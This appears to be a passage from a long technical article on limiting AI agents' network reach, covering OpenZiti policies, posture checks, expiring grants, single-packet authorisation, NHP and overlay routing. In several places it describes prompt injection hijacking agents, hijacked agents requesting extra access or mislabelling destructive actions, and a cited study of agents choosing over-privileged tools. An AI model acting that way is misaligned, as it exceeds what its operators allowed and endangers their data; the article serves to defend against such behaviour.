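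Suppose a support agent stops working. To check whether the policy is the cause, an engineer adds a rule that lets all identities dial all services. OpenZiti has a special tag for this, `#all`, which NetFoundry describes as useful for simple set-ups, development and testing. NetFoundry's example of creating a service policy from the command line grants this same access.

If the engineer forgets to remove the rule, P contains all 240 pairs. The three original rules remain and still look right, but they no longer restrict anything. Even deleting the coding rule would not remove the coding agents' access to any service. A narrower mistake is easier to miss. A rule that lets all identities dial only the customer database adds 15 pairs, bringing the total to 84, or 35 per cent. The 12 coding agents, which may read web pages and other people's code, then have a path to customer records.

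Each rule may look reasonable on its own, but an administrator can catch such mistakes by working out the combined effect of all the rules. OpenZiti's policy advisor shows whether an identity may dial or bind a service and whether the two share a router. But the problems NetFoundry says the advisor can find, such as an identity with no services or a service that nobody can use, all involve too little access.

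### Checks on the agent's machine

OpenZiti calls its conditions posture checks, and NetFoundry's *Posture Checks* lists five types. They cover the operating system and its version, the hardware address of the network card, multi-factor authentication with a one-time code, whether certain programs are running, and membership of a Windows domain. None tests the time of day or the task. They suit an employee's laptop better than an agent's container, where nobody is present to type a code. A company that wants other conditions needs separate software to add and remove permissions, much as Agyn's orchestrator creates and deletes identities.

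The most useful check for agents is probably the one for running programs, which can compare a program's file with an expected hash (a short value calculated from the file's contents). A company could use it to require that a monitoring program is running. However, OpenZiti's software on the agent's machine collects and submits this information, so an attacker who controlled the machine could presumably send false answers. The check is therefore weaker evidence than a security chip's signed measurement.

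In one of OpenZiti's two modes, routers apply posture checks whenever an identity dials or binds a service, and end active connections if a check later fails, according to NetFoundry's *OIDC Posture Checks*. But only one service policy has to pass, so if one policy requires checks for a connection and another allows it without them, the identity always gets access.

### Fixed criteria and weighted scores

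NIST's 2020 guide to zero trust describes two ways for a policy engine to decide whether to grant access. A criteria-based engine grants access only if the request meets every condition set for that resource. A score-based engine gives each piece of information a weight, adds up the results and grants access if the total is above a threshold. Otherwise, it can refuse or reduce access, for example by letting an agent read a file but not change it.

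Suppose a score-based engine gives an agent 30 points for attested software, 30 for running on a known platform, 20 for asking at a usual hour and 20 for behaving as it usually does. If the threshold is 65, an agent that fails attestation but passes everything else scores 70 and gets its path. The engine would have refused the agent if attestation were required.

A score is harder to verify than a list of criteria. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent can ever reach payroll without attestation can find the answer in the list. With a score, she has to know every weight and work out which other inputs could make up for the missing attestation. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have more than a million combinations. If all 20 are required, only one combination grants access, but a weighted score could grant it for hundreds of thousands. NIST also notes that the weights may be part of a proprietary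 algorithm, in which case the auditor may be unable to do the calculation. If the score depends on past behaviour, the engine may also refuse a request today that it granted yesterday.

NIST still sees advantages in scores, particularly when the engine takes a subject's history into account. Its example is a personnel employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day. An engine that tracks this history can raise an alert when the number passes 100, whereas one that evaluates each request separately might miss the change. An agent's history may be less informative because its work varies so much between tasks.

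A company can combine the two by defining P with fixed rules and using the score only to refuse connections that P allows. Then even a badly tuned score cannot give an agent a path outside P, and the auditor can still list everything the agent could ever reach directly.

### Grants that expire

A standing grant lasts until someone removes it, while a just-in-time grant gives an agent access when a task calls for it and ends after a set period. If all 69 pairs in the example are open around the clock, the total is 69 × 24 = 1,656 pair-hours a day. If each is open for two hours a day, the total is 138, a twelfth as much.

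Expiring grants protect against prompt injection less than that ratio suggests, because an injection usually takes effect while the agent is working and its grants are active. Expiry protects better against an attacker who takes over an idle agent, and it also stops the agent from using paths granted for yesterday's task during today's.

An agent often has to request access itself, since nobody else may know what it needs next. But a hijacked agent can request access too, so something outside the agent has to decide whether to grant it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes leaving this decision to an issuer, a trusted program that hands out short-lived credentials. The paper treats the model, everything it reads, its sub-agents and any AI adviser as potentially hostile.

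The issuer works within three limits. The baseline is the small amount of access an agent has at all times. The envelope, which the agent's owner sets, is the most access it can obtain without a policy change. The ceiling, which the organisation's security staff set, rules out dangerous combinations of access. A support agent's baseline might be the ticket system and the model interface, with the customer database also in its envelope. The issuer could then grant it access to the database for half an hour without anyone's approval, but a request for payroll would fail unless the owner changed the policy.

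One ceiling rule forbids an agent from having all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things elsewhere. Once an agent has any of these, it counts as having it until the platform discards the agent's context (the text the model is working from). For example, a support agent that has read a stranger's email and then the customer database cannot get a path to an outside website, even if it gives up access to the database first, because its context may still contain the records.

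Extra access also uses up part of the agent's budget, which refills over time. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a basic weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The issuer multiplies this amount by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent already has. If the combination consists of three properties, the multiplier is 1.5 for an agent that has one of them and 3 for an agent that has two, and the issuer refuses the third. Repeated requests increase the amount further. The budget limits how much extra access even a hostile agent can accumulate, and a cooperative agent can see the amounts and choose a plan that uses less of it. Whether models would do so is uncertain. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents, over 30 per cent of the time, chose a tool with more privilege than necessary. They present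 their own scheme as a research proposal and have not tested it.

Requests beyond the envelope go to a person, who may approve too readily. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. That could mean users were careless or most of the requests were reasonable. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends reducing the number of prompts by letting one approval cover all the steps that carry out the same decision. It also recommends telling the user what additional access a request involves and whether a less intrusive option exists. Having another AI model approve requests would save people's time, but an attacker might be able to manipulate that model too.

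Approvals can also go out of date. An agent may prepare a deployment, lose its approval, and deploy anyway, relying on the earlier approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, execute approved calls without rechecking the approval. It proposes an expiring permission that works once, for one exact action. A network grant is much less strict, because a path that stays open for half an hour can carry any number of requests. Only the service, or a proxy that can parse the requests, can limit the agent to one approved action.

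### The case for identity-defined reachability

In *AI-Speed Risk Requires Identity-Defined Reachability*, Griffiths (2026) argues for organising a whole network around such policies. The Cloud Security Alliance published the article in July 2026, but Griffiths works for NetFoundry, which sells this kind of network.

AI is shortening the time between discovering a software flaw and exploiting it, he writes, while people still have to test and install the repairs. He cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that 31 per cent of breaches began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability. If only the few identities that need a service can reach it, its owners have more time to repair it safely. He adds that a recent directive from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, treats public exposure as one factor in how urgently an organisation must repair a flaw.

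Griffiths wants to hide services that companies meant to be private but left widely reachable, such as internal administration tools, and services that are public only because making them private was too much trouble. He accepts that a public website has to stay public, and says it needs strong protection and fast repairs. He calls the trouble of setting up private access the "connectivity tax". Several teams may have to change firewalls, routing, VPN profiles and DNS to open one new path, so people leave broad access in place, and "temporary" exceptions become permanent. Agents would make this worse because they constantly need new paths. He argues that identity-defined reachability lets an administrator write a single rule about an identity and a service instead.

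He also wants fixed policy to remove most possible connections before a more dynamic system judges the rest. For agents, he advises that labels marking an action as reversible or high-risk come from a tool's designers or the control plane, because a hijacked agent could label a destructive action harmless. He adds that individually permitted steps can combine into something nobody intended to allow.

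The mechanism is plausible, since an attacker cannot exploit a flaw in a service that no compromised machine can reach. The savings and the overall reduction in risk are less certain, because Griffiths gives no measurements of either and no independent test seems to exist. The Verizon figure covers how breaches start, but not how many of them a network like this would have stopped.

### Discovering needs and letting go of exceptions

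Somebody still has to find out which connections are necessary. NIST advises organisations to survey their machines, users, data flows and business processes before moving to zero trust, and warns that incomplete knowledge will usually cause the policy engine to refuse legitimate requests. It adds that few organisations get their policies right the first time, and suggests starting in a reporting-only mode, much as Google did before it enforced default deny.

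Griffiths proposes something similar on a smaller scale. A company picks one troublesome connection, watches which identities request it, and gradually tightens the rule until only certain identities can connect, for a limited time and with approval. This avoids surveying everything at once. But a log of requests doesn't show which connections agents need. If an agent is already overreaching while the company is watching, the company may write its unnecessary connections into the policy as normal traffic.

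Even a policy that starts out correct tends to become too broad over time, which engineers call policy drift. This is partly because a missing permission makes an agent fail, and someone asks for a fix within the hour, while a permission that is no longer needed causes no failure and so draws no complaint. Suppose the company with 20 agents adds two pairs a week as exceptions and never removes any. After a year it has 69 + 104 = 173 allowed pairs, or 72 per cent of all possible pairs, even though nobody wrote a rule for "all".

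Rules based on identity can still grant more access than needed. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8 per cent of which had more privilege than they needed, and a vendor's study in which cloud identities used only 1 per cent of their permissions. These figures concern cloud and software permissions, not network paths, but those permissions were already assigned by identity rather than address. If rules become easier to write, people may write more of them.

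Expiry dates work better because anyone who still needs an exception has to ask for it again. If each exception lasts two weeks, the company never has more than about four at a time. However, work stops when nobody renews an exception in time.

### Tasks whose needs nobody knows in advance

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends basing an agent's permissions on its current task rather than its lasting identity. For a coding agent asked to fix a spelling mistake, that could mean a path to the repository and the model interface but not to the test database. But it is hard to know what a task will require. A phone app can ask for permissions when the user installs it because its developers know what it does. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) points out that this assumption fails for agents, and *Systems Security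 Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes writing suitable policies for them as an unsolved problem.

One approach is to predict the permissions an agent needs from its task description. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this with 600 written tasks for six departments of an invented company. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needed, from a set of 15 that included reading a database and sending external email. Noyan gave each permission a risk weight from 1 to 3, trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

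Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9 per cent of the weighted total. Adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4 per cent, but that figure includes permissions removed wrongly, and 23 per cent of the test tasks lost at least one they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model tested for comparison, left only 11 per cent of tasks without a permission they needed at its main setting, but gave 42 per cent of tasks at least one they didn't need. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that a system fit for real use must leave fewer than 10 per cent of tasks without a needed permission and have a precision of at least 0.90 (roughly, nine in ten permissions granted are necessary). No version met both conditions.

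Noyan also tried fixed bans on risky combinations of permissions, such as reading an uploaded file and making web requests. When the system applied these bans to a department's full set of permissions, without the model's predictions, they blocked between 6 and 31 per cent of legitimate tasks in three departments. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions in the banned pair. A system that blocked one permission only after an agent had used the other would avoid most of these errors, though Noyan did not build one. Using the model's predictions also carries a risk, because an attacker who can alter the task description can make the model grant too many permissions.

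*PRISM* (2026) learns roles by removing tools and observing whether an agent can still finish its task. It reports cutting each role's privileges by 78.3 per cent, with agents completing 78.2 per cent of tasks. Some of the failures would probably have happened with full access too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and argues for measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

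Another approach doesn't need a complete prediction. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* proposes authorising a limited exploration first. The agent uses what it learns to look for a plan within its existing access, and asks separately for anything more. An agent investigating last night's sales report might start with the log server and a description of the database, then request the database itself once the logs point to it. The log server would have to be safe to read first, because logs often contain text that outsiders typed, and an instruction injected there could influence every later request.

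## Hiding services from callers that have not been authorised

Suppose the policy lets report-agent connect to sales-db but not to payroll. On an ordinary network, the agent could still connect to the payroll server and attack the code that runs before login. Systems that authorise callers before connecting them try to prevent this by hiding the service, so that an unauthorised caller gets no response.

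### What a listening port exposes

A service that accepts connections listens on a port, so the operating system passes its program whatever arrives for that port number. With TCP, the protocol that carries most of this traffic, the caller first sends a short packet called a SYN, and the caller can see from the operating system's reply that a service is there. The caller's next bytes go to the service's program, usually to its TLS library and then to its login code. Anyone who can reach the port can run this code as often as they like, on input they choose.

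Mutual TLS does not remove the exposure, because the caller can still trigger the code that checks certificates. *Network-Infrastructure Hiding Protocol* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library that became public in 2014. A caller could send a short test message and overstate its length, and the server would fill out its reply with up to 64 kilobytes of its own memory. That memory sometimes contained passwords or the server's private key, and the caller did not have to log in to get it.

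The Cloud Security Alliance's *Stealth Mode SDP for Zero Trust Network Infrastructure* (2026) describes a more recent case. From August 2025, attackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite to steal data and install ransomware on remotely reachable servers without authenticating. The paper argues that hiding the servers would have prevented this. That seems right for servers used only by one company's employees, because the company can give each employee a key, but a server that the public uses has to stay visible.

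Internal services may be just as exposed, since an agent that can run code can scan ports from inside the firewall. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Zero Trust Needs to Start at the Session Layer* (2026) mentions management interfaces and forgotten test services as places where attackers find flaws they can exploit before login. An administrator cannot write a rule to block a service she has forgotten. Griffiths therefore argues for default deny, because otherwise an unknown service stays reachable until someone discovers it.

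### Port knocking and single-packet authorisation

Port knocking is an early way to hide a port. The firewall drops every packet, but a program watches which ports callers try. If a caller sends packets to, say, ports 7000, 9000 and 8000 in that order, the program tells the firewall to open the real port to the caller's address. With 65,535 possible ports, there are about 280 trillion sequences of three, so guessing is impractical. But the sequence crosses the network unencrypted, so anyone who captures it can repeat it.

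Single-packet authorisation (SPA) replaces the sequence with one packet containing a code that only the holder of a secret key can calculate. SPA became the basis of the software-defined perimeter (SDP), whose specification the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2014 and revised in 2022. A 2021 draft of the revision, *Software-Defined Perimeter (SDP) Specification 2.0*, traces the model to classified US government networks, where a gateway hid each server until a user had authenticated. According to the draft, version 1 contained little about access policies, enrolment or "non-person entities" such as software, which would include AI agents.

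The draft recommends these fields for the packet:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Client ID (optional) | Identifies the user and device, for systems that treat each client separately |
| Nonce | Adds 16 random bits to discourage reuse of a packet |
| Timestamp | Lets the receiver reject a packet after a short time, such as 15 to 30 seconds |
| Source address | Gives the public IP address from which the caller will connect |
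| Message type and message (optional) | Can name the service the caller wants |
| One-time password | Proves knowledge of the shared secret |
| Counter (optional) | Changes the one-time password for each packet |
| HMAC | Protects all the other fields against forgery and alteration |

An HMAC is a code that the caller's software calculates from a secret key, K, and the rest of the packet, m. The software passes K and m through a hash function to get t = HMAC(K, m), and puts t at the end of the packet. The receiver also has K, so it can repeat the calculation and discard the packet if the results differ. With the recommended hash function, t has 256 bits, so an attacker who doesn't know K has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of guessing it. Changing even one bit of m, such as a bit of the source address, requires a new t.

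The HMAC alone does not stop replay, because an exact copy of a valid packet has a valid code. The timestamp makes old copies useless, but if packets are valid for 30 seconds, a copy sent after five would still pass. The counter stops this if the receiver remembers the last number it accepted and rejects any that is not higher. If an attacker intercepts the packet and delivers it first, the source address limits what they gain, since the receiver opens the port only to the address inside the packet.

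These checks can also lock out legitimate callers. If an agent's clock is a minute slow, its packets arrive already expired. If several clients share a counter, one of them can send a very high counter value and make the receiver reject everyone else's packets. According to the draft, designers should guard against this risk.

### What the gateway opens

The SDP specification defines three roles. The initiating host is the machine that starts a connection, such as the one report-agent runs on. The accepting host receives the connection, and is either the service's own machine or a gateway in front of that machine. The controller decides which initiating hosts may connect to which accepting hosts.

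With a gateway in front of sales-db, the procedure is as follows:

1. The gateway starts, authenticates to the controller and ignores everyone else.
2. Software on the agent's machine sends an SPA packet to the controller, then makes a mutual TLS connection and authenticates.
3. The controller looks up which services the agent may use. It sends the gateway a list of these, along with the agent's SPA secret and counter.
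4. The controller sends the agent's machine the same list of services, with the addresses of their gateways. Payroll is not on the list.
5. The agent's machine sends an SPA packet to the gateway, which checks it and allows a connection from that source address.
6. The two make a mutual TLS connection, and the gateway passes the agent's data to sales-db.

The gateway therefore opens one port to one address. The draft does not specify how long the port should stay open. A gateway might, for example, remove the permission after 30 seconds but let any connection that started in that time continue. Another program at the same address would then have only 30 seconds to try to connect to the port.

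A gateway can receive SPA packets over UDP or TCP. UDP has no opening handshake, so the gateway can read the packet, reject it and send nothing back. With TCP, the gateway has to answer the caller's SYN before it can receive the SPA packet, so a scanner will see an open port. The gateway can still refuse a caller before the more computationally intensive TLS handshake.

Hiding also makes attacks easier to notice. Every legitimate caller starts with an SPA packet, so the draft says a gateway should treat any other first packet as an attack. An overreaching agent that scanned the internal network could therefore set off an alarm with its first packet to a gateway. Faulty or badly configured software would set it off too, so the alarm alone doesn't show that the agent did anything hostile.

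### The Network-Infrastructure Hiding Protocol

A caller using SPA gets no reply, so it doesn't know whether its packet arrived or when the port will open, and has to keep trying to connect. The gateway itself often does the checking, and may slow down when many callers arrive together. The Network-Infrastructure Hiding Protocol (NHP) is an attempt to solve both problems.

NHP moves the checking to a separate server, which is the controller in the sense of the earlier sections. NHP's "access controller" is an enforcement point that sits near the service and keeps its firewall closed. The software on the caller's machine is an "NHP-Agent", whether or not AI is involved.

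When report-agent needs sales-db, this software sends the server an encrypted request, called a knock, with its identity, a fingerprint of its machine and the name of the service. The server authenticates the caller and checks with a policy system whether to allow the connection. If the connection is allowed, the server instructs the access controller to open a path for the caller's address. It waits for confirmation before sending the caller the service's address, an access token and an expiry time. An unauthorised caller gets no reply.

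The service's name can also stay out of public DNS, so a caller learns the address only from the server's reply. Chen describes StealthDNS, a program that does this on the caller's machine. An application looks up a name as usual, StealthDNS sends the knock, and an unauthorised caller gets the answer that the name doesn't exist.

NHP also replaces SPA's shared secret with key pairs. An intruder who steals a gateway's copy of a shared secret can forge packets from the callers who use it. With key pairs, the receiving side needs only the caller's public key, which can't be used to impersonate the caller.

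The reply makes connections more reliable, but its timing could reveal that a service exists. The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges in its NHP paper that an attacker watching the traffic could infer this even though the contents are encrypted. On a slow network, the opening may also expire before the caller can use it. An administrator can allow more time, but that exposes the port for longer.

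Chen's draft recommends a default session of four hours and requires the server to be able to end it sooner. An agent may run for only a minute, and unless the server closes the path when the agent stops, the next program to get the agent's address could find the port still open, although it would need valid credentials to log in.

The alliance's paper also says NHP's key operations are 50 to 100 times faster than SPA's. But it compares NHP's elliptic-curve cryptography with versions of SPA that use RSA, an older kind of public-key cryptography. The packet in the 2021 SDP draft relies on an HMAC, which takes far less computing than either. That draft advises against any public-key calculation until a quick check has removed junk packets. NHP derives its HMAC key from the elliptic-curve exchange, so its server apparently has to do the public-key calculation before it can check the HMAC. Chen's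 draft proposes protecting against floods with rate limits and puzzles for callers to solve.

NHP is not yet a standard. Chen submitted the current draft to the IETF as an individual in April 2026, after an earlier version, OpenNHP's *Network-Infrastructure Hiding Protocol (NHP)* (2025). The current draft expires on 25 October 2026 unless a new version replaces it. The IETF mailing list for the subject does not belong to a working group, and its members were still discussing a charter in April. Technical details are also unsettled, so programs written from different documents could not communicate. The alliance's paper gives each packet a header of 160 or 224 bytes, while Chen's draft specifies 32 bytes but lists fields that add up to 28.

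### Services that only dial out

With SPA and NHP, the firewall opens a port to authorised callers. Outbound-only hosting doesn't need an open port, because most firewalls let an internal machine connect out and receive replies on that connection, even when they block all incoming connections.

A hosting program next to sales-db connects to a relay, authenticates and keeps the connection open. The software on report-agent's machine also connects to the relay and authenticates. If the policy allows the agent to use sales-db, the relay sends the agent's data over the hosting program's open connection, and the hosting program passes it to the database. In OpenZiti, the hosting program is the identity with bind permission, and edge routers act as relays. A large overlay may pass the data through several routers.

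The firewall drops packets from scanners on the internet, so they cannot reach the database. The agent does not need to know the database's address, and there is no opening that another program sharing the agent's address could use.

But the database may still be exposed inside the building. The hosting program usually connects to it over an ordinary local connection. If the database also listens on the internal network, an agent on that network can bypass the relay and connect to it directly. An administrator can prevent this by configuring the database to accept connections only from the hosting program. Alternatively, developers can build the overlay's software into the service. Griffiths points out that OpenZiti provides code libraries for this, and a service that uses them for all its connections doesn't need to listen on a port of its own.

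An attacker can use outbound connections in the same way. A hijacked agent with unrestricted egress could connect to the attacker's relay and give outsiders a route to an internal service. Hiding services therefore works best when the agent's outbound connections are also limited.

### What version 3 of the architecture guide changed

The 2021 draft requires every SDP system to support SPA. According to Griffiths, version 3 of the Cloud Security Alliance's architecture guide, released in 2026, keeps SPA as one valid technique and adds NHP and outbound-only connections. A company can therefore follow the guide without using SPA. The guide groups outbound-only connections with "identity-first connectivity", which uses connection-defined rules.

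Version 3 of the guide also covers connections between programs, including those between agents and their tools. Earlier guidance was mostly about people connecting to company servers, often as a replacement for a VPN. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Software-Defined Perimeter* (2025), a notice inviting comments on the guide, also mentions mobile devices, industrial equipment and networks that are partly in the cloud. Griffiths has a stake in how people read these changes, because his example of identity-first connectivity is OpenZiti, the software behind his employer's products.

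### The objection that this is obscurity

Hiding a service can look like security by obscurity, which is protection that depends on attackers not knowing how a system works or where it is. Engineers distrust such protection because these facts tend to leak. A common test, which goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, is to assume the attacker knows everything about the system except the key.

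SPA passes this test if it is well built. An attacker may know the gateway's address, the port, the packet format and the exact software version, but without K she cannot produce a packet that the gateway will accept. Port knocking fails because its only secret is a sequence that anyone watching the network can read. Removing a name from DNS also fails as a defence by itself, because IPv4, the older form of internet address, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a scanner to try them all. NHP still protects a service whose address is known, because the firewall blocks callers who have not authenticated.

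The reply depends on a key that is long enough and stays secret. One sample message in the 2021 draft has room for only a 32-bit SPA secret, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. An attacker who captured one packet could test every value against the packet's HMAC in a few hours on an ordinary computer. The draft says its message formats are only illustrative, and RFC 4226, the standard it cites for one-time passwords, requires at least 128 bits.

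An SPA secret in an ordinary file can leak from an agent's machine, just as a private key can. An outsider who obtains it can write SPA packets containing her own address. She still needs a valid certificate for the mutual TLS connection, but she can reach the port and attack the code behind it. The damage is worse if all clients share one secret, as they may in systems that leave out the client ID. One leak then exposes every service that relies on that secret, and the administrator has to replace it on every machine.

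### What remains exposed

Every method leaves some program that must read packets from unauthorised callers. With SPA over UDP, that program is the code that checks the packet. It can be short, which leaves less room for mistakes than a database and a TLS library, but anyone could exploit a flaw in it. A relay usually exposes more code. It must listen on a port that both agents and hosting programs can reach, and unless something like SPA protects it, it will begin a TLS handshake with any caller. An attacker could then exploit a flaw like Heartbleed in the relay's TLS library before logging in.

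Exposing fewer programs still helps. When someone finds a flaw in a TLS library, a company with 200 internal services and two relays can patch the relays first. But an attacker who takes over a relay or gateway may gain a position in front of many services, and the controller is an even more valuable target.

Shared source addresses are another weakness of SPA and NHP. Suppose 20 agents run behind an address translator, so their traffic all reaches the gateway from one address. When report-agent sends a valid packet, the gateway opens the sales-db port to that address, and the other 19 agents can reach the port too. They don't have report-agent's certificate, so they should fail the TLS handshake, but they can send bytes to the code that performs it. While the port is open, sales-db is no better hidden from them than it would be on an ordinary network. The same problem can arise when an agent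 and a compromised tool server share the address of one Kubernetes pod.

Giving each agent its own address would prevent this. In NHP, the order to open a path can also include the caller's source port, which narrows the opening. Chen's draft has the caller present its access token to the access controller, which would help if the controller checked the token before passing on any data. If the controller only changes a firewall rule, the rule will apply to all traffic that matches it.

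### Scanning and floods

Checking an HMAC takes little computation. If each check takes a gateway one microsecond, a single processor core can discard a million forged packets a second. A TLS handshake involves public-key calculations and can take hundreds of times as long, so a gateway that rejects unauthorised callers before the handshake can withstand a much larger flood of connection attempts.

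The gateway cannot protect the network link that leads to it. An attacker who knows the gateway's address and sends ten gigabits a second towards a one-gigabit link will crowd out legitimate packets before the gateway can check them. The alliance suggests that an NHP server could give different callers different addresses for a service that runs in several places, so a flood aimed at one address would leave the others working. The NHP server would still need an address that callers could find.

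The Cloud Security Alliance's 2014 contest tested resistance to intrusion, so it doesn't show how many legitimate callers could have connected during a flood. When the alliance put a draft of its NHP paper, *Applying ZT Principles with Network-Infrastructure Hiding Protocol* (2025), out for comment, an engineer named Luis Cantu asked what evidence there was that NHP worked in real conditions and how it performed on large networks. The reply, which gave no measurements, said that attackers cannot exploit what they cannot discover and that performance depends on the implementation.

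### Agents that already have permission

Hiding a service protects it only from agents that lack permission to reach it. Chen's draft lists compromised machines with valid credentials and insiders with legitimate access among the threats that NHP does not address, and a hijacked agent may fit both descriptions. If an attacker uses prompt injection to direct a support agent to copy the customer database, the software on the agent's machine still sends a valid packet, and the gateway opens the port. The agent can then misuse its login or exploit a flaw in the database's code, as it could if the database were not hidden.

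SPA can also give such an agent a small extra channel. The 2021 draft suggests that sensors could send their readings in the packet's message field, without opening a connection or passing another policy check. This works only if the receiver is set up to accept the data, so it is not a way into an ordinary gateway. But a company that enabled it for agents would be accepting their data before any of its later controls applied.

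In the earlier example of 20 agents and 12 services, if the ten services that the finance agent has no permission to use are properly hidden, a hijacked finance agent cannot directly exploit flaws in them, including flaws that nobody has discovered yet. The two services it may use, the ledger and the model interface, are as exposed to it as before.

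## How an overlay network opens, carries and closes an authorised path

Once the policy lets report-agent use sales-db, software still has to build the path between them, carry the data and close the path. NetFoundry documents how OpenZiti does this in enough detail to follow one connection from login to shutdown. Some details depend on the version. Version 2.0, released in May 2026, is the current long-term release. By late August, OpenZiti had reached 2.0.3, and version 2.1, which changes how agents get permission to connect, was in its second pre-release.

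### What exists before the agent asks

Much of the route is in place before any agent needs it. According to NetFoundry's *Data flow explainer*, each router connects to the controller on startup. The controller uses this control channel to configure the router and send it details of the other routers. The router then opens links to them, forming a mesh that could carry traffic for any agent.

The last stretch, from a router to the service, depends on a terminator, a record of how that router can reach the service. A hosting program with bind permission connects to an edge router and requests a terminator, which is removed when the program disconnects. An administrator can also create a static terminator with a fixed address, which remains until someone deletes it, its service or its router. If the database moves and another program takes over the old address, agents' queries could therefore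 go to the wrong program.

### From login to the first byte of data

Report-agent's software first authenticates to the controller, for example with its certificate. It then receives an access token, which lasts 30 minutes by default, and a refresh token, which lasts 24 hours. NetFoundry's *Session Types* explains that the software can exchange the refresh token for a new access token without logging in again. If authentication fails, the controller returns error 401, the standard web code for a caller that has not proved its identity. Since OpenZiti 2.0, these errors have included a header showing whether a token was missing, expired or invalid.

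To make these tokens harder to misuse if copied, OpenZiti can write a fingerprint of the agent's certificate into them. The controller then refreshes a token only over a connection that uses the matching certificate, and using that certificate requires its private key. An agent that logs in with a password can get a certificate for this purpose by sending a public key during login. These certificates last a year, much longer than most agent runs.

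The software next requests a sales-db session from the controller. The controller checks that the policy lets this identity dial the service, then returns a session token and a list of edge routers the agent can use. If report-agent requests payroll instead, the controller issues no session token, so the agent has none to present to a router when it tries to dial.

The software then connects to the listed routers with mutual TLS, presents its access token, and uses whichever router connects fastest. The router rejects the connection unless the token is valid and the certificate matches it. One connection to a router can carry traffic for all the agent's services, so opening a path to another service does not require a new TLS handshake.

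To open the path, the software sends the router a dial request with the session token. This router, called the initiating router, then requests a circuit from the controller. A circuit is a route through the overlay from the initiating router to a terminating router that can reach the database. The controller chooses the route, sends routing table entries to the routers along it, and instructs the terminating router to contact the service. Once this succeeds, the controller notifies the initiating router and data can flow. In the version described in NetFoundry's *Service dial*, the agent's software sends the dial request directly to the controller. In both versions, the controller has to create the circuit before the agent's data can reach the database.

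Version 2.1 removes the separate session request when both the edge router and the agent's software support a method called Connect-V2. The router then decides whether the agent may dial the service, using its own copy of the policies and posture data that the controller distributes. Other connections still use sessions. OpenZiti says the new method reduces delays and the load on the controller, especially for identities that dial many services. However, a router with an out-of-date copy of the policies could let an agent open a path that the controller would have refused.

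### Errors that reveal the network

An agent with permission may still fail to connect. NetFoundry's *Circuit create error codes* lists the possible causes, including these:

| Code | Cause |
|---|---|
| `NO_TERMINATORS` | The service has no terminators, usually because its host has lost its connection |
| `NO_PATH` | The controller cannot find a route between the two routers |
| `ROUTER_ERR_CONN_REFUSED` | The machine behind the terminating router refused the connection |
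| `ROUTER_ERR_DIAL_TIMED_OUT` | The terminating router got no answer in time |
| `ROUTER_ERR_PORT_NOT_ALLOWED` | The requested port is outside the range configured for the service |
| `ROUTER_ERR_REJECTED_BY_APPLICATION` | The hosting program turned the connection down |

Since version 2.0, a failed dial returns the circuit's identifier and, when available, the underlying error. This helps engineers find faults, but it can also give an agent information about the network. *Dial failed*, a post by andikapri on the OpenZiti forum, includes an error that contains the identifiers of a router and a terminator. These identifiers alone would not let an agent connect to anything. The leak could be more serious if an administrator defines one service that covers many addresses or ports. A hijacked agent might then be able to tell from the errors which of them are in use, much as it would from a port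 scan.

### How the controller chooses a route

There may be several routes to sales-db, especially if copies of the database run in different places. The controller gives each route a cost and picks the cheapest:

cost = link costs + router costs + terminator cost

A link's cost depends on its round-trip time, the time a message takes to reach the next router and come back. Administrators can set a router's cost, and a minimum cost per router discourages unnecessary detours. The terminator's cost combines a fixed amount with one that rises with the number of circuits using it, which spreads the load between hosts. A failed dial also raises the terminator's cost temporarily. The controller finds the lowest-cost route between routers using Dijkstra's algorithm, which starts at the initiating router and repeatedly extends the lowest-cost route found so far.

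Suppose report-agent connects to router A. Copies of the database are available through routers B and C, but the copy reached through C is busy. Each router adds 10 to a path's routing cost, and each millisecond of round-trip time on a link adds 1.

| Route | Links | Routers | Terminator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 35 | 20 | 5 | 60 |
| A → C → B | 12 + 15 = 27 | 30 | 5 | 62 |
| A → C | 12 | 20 | 40 | 72 |

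The controller picks the direct route to B. Without the router costs, it would have picked the detour through C, which would have cost 32 against 40 for the direct route. If most of the connections to the copy at C close and its terminator cost falls to 10, the route A → C will cost only 42, so the next agent to dial will be connected to that copy.

The calculation measures speed and load, but not trustworthiness. A hosting program can set the fixed part of its terminator's cost through OpenZiti's library. An attacker who took over a program with permission to bind sales-db could presumably set a low cost and attract most of the agents' queries. This is another reason to give very few agents permission to bind services.

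### What a router can read

OpenZiti encrypts an agent's data in two layers, as NetFoundry's *Connection security* describes. The outer layer, mutual TLS, protects one connection at a time. The agent's software encrypts a message for the initiating router, which removes this layer, finds the next router and encrypts the message again for that link.

The inner layer protects data along the whole route from the agent's overlay software to the hosting software. Both ends use the libsodium cryptographic library, and the routers between them don't have the keys. A router therefore can't read the query inside a message, but it can see which circuit the message belongs to, how large it is and when it arrives. This information can help detect an attack. If report-agent normally sends a few kilobytes an hour and suddenly sends two gigabytes, the change will be visible at the routers.

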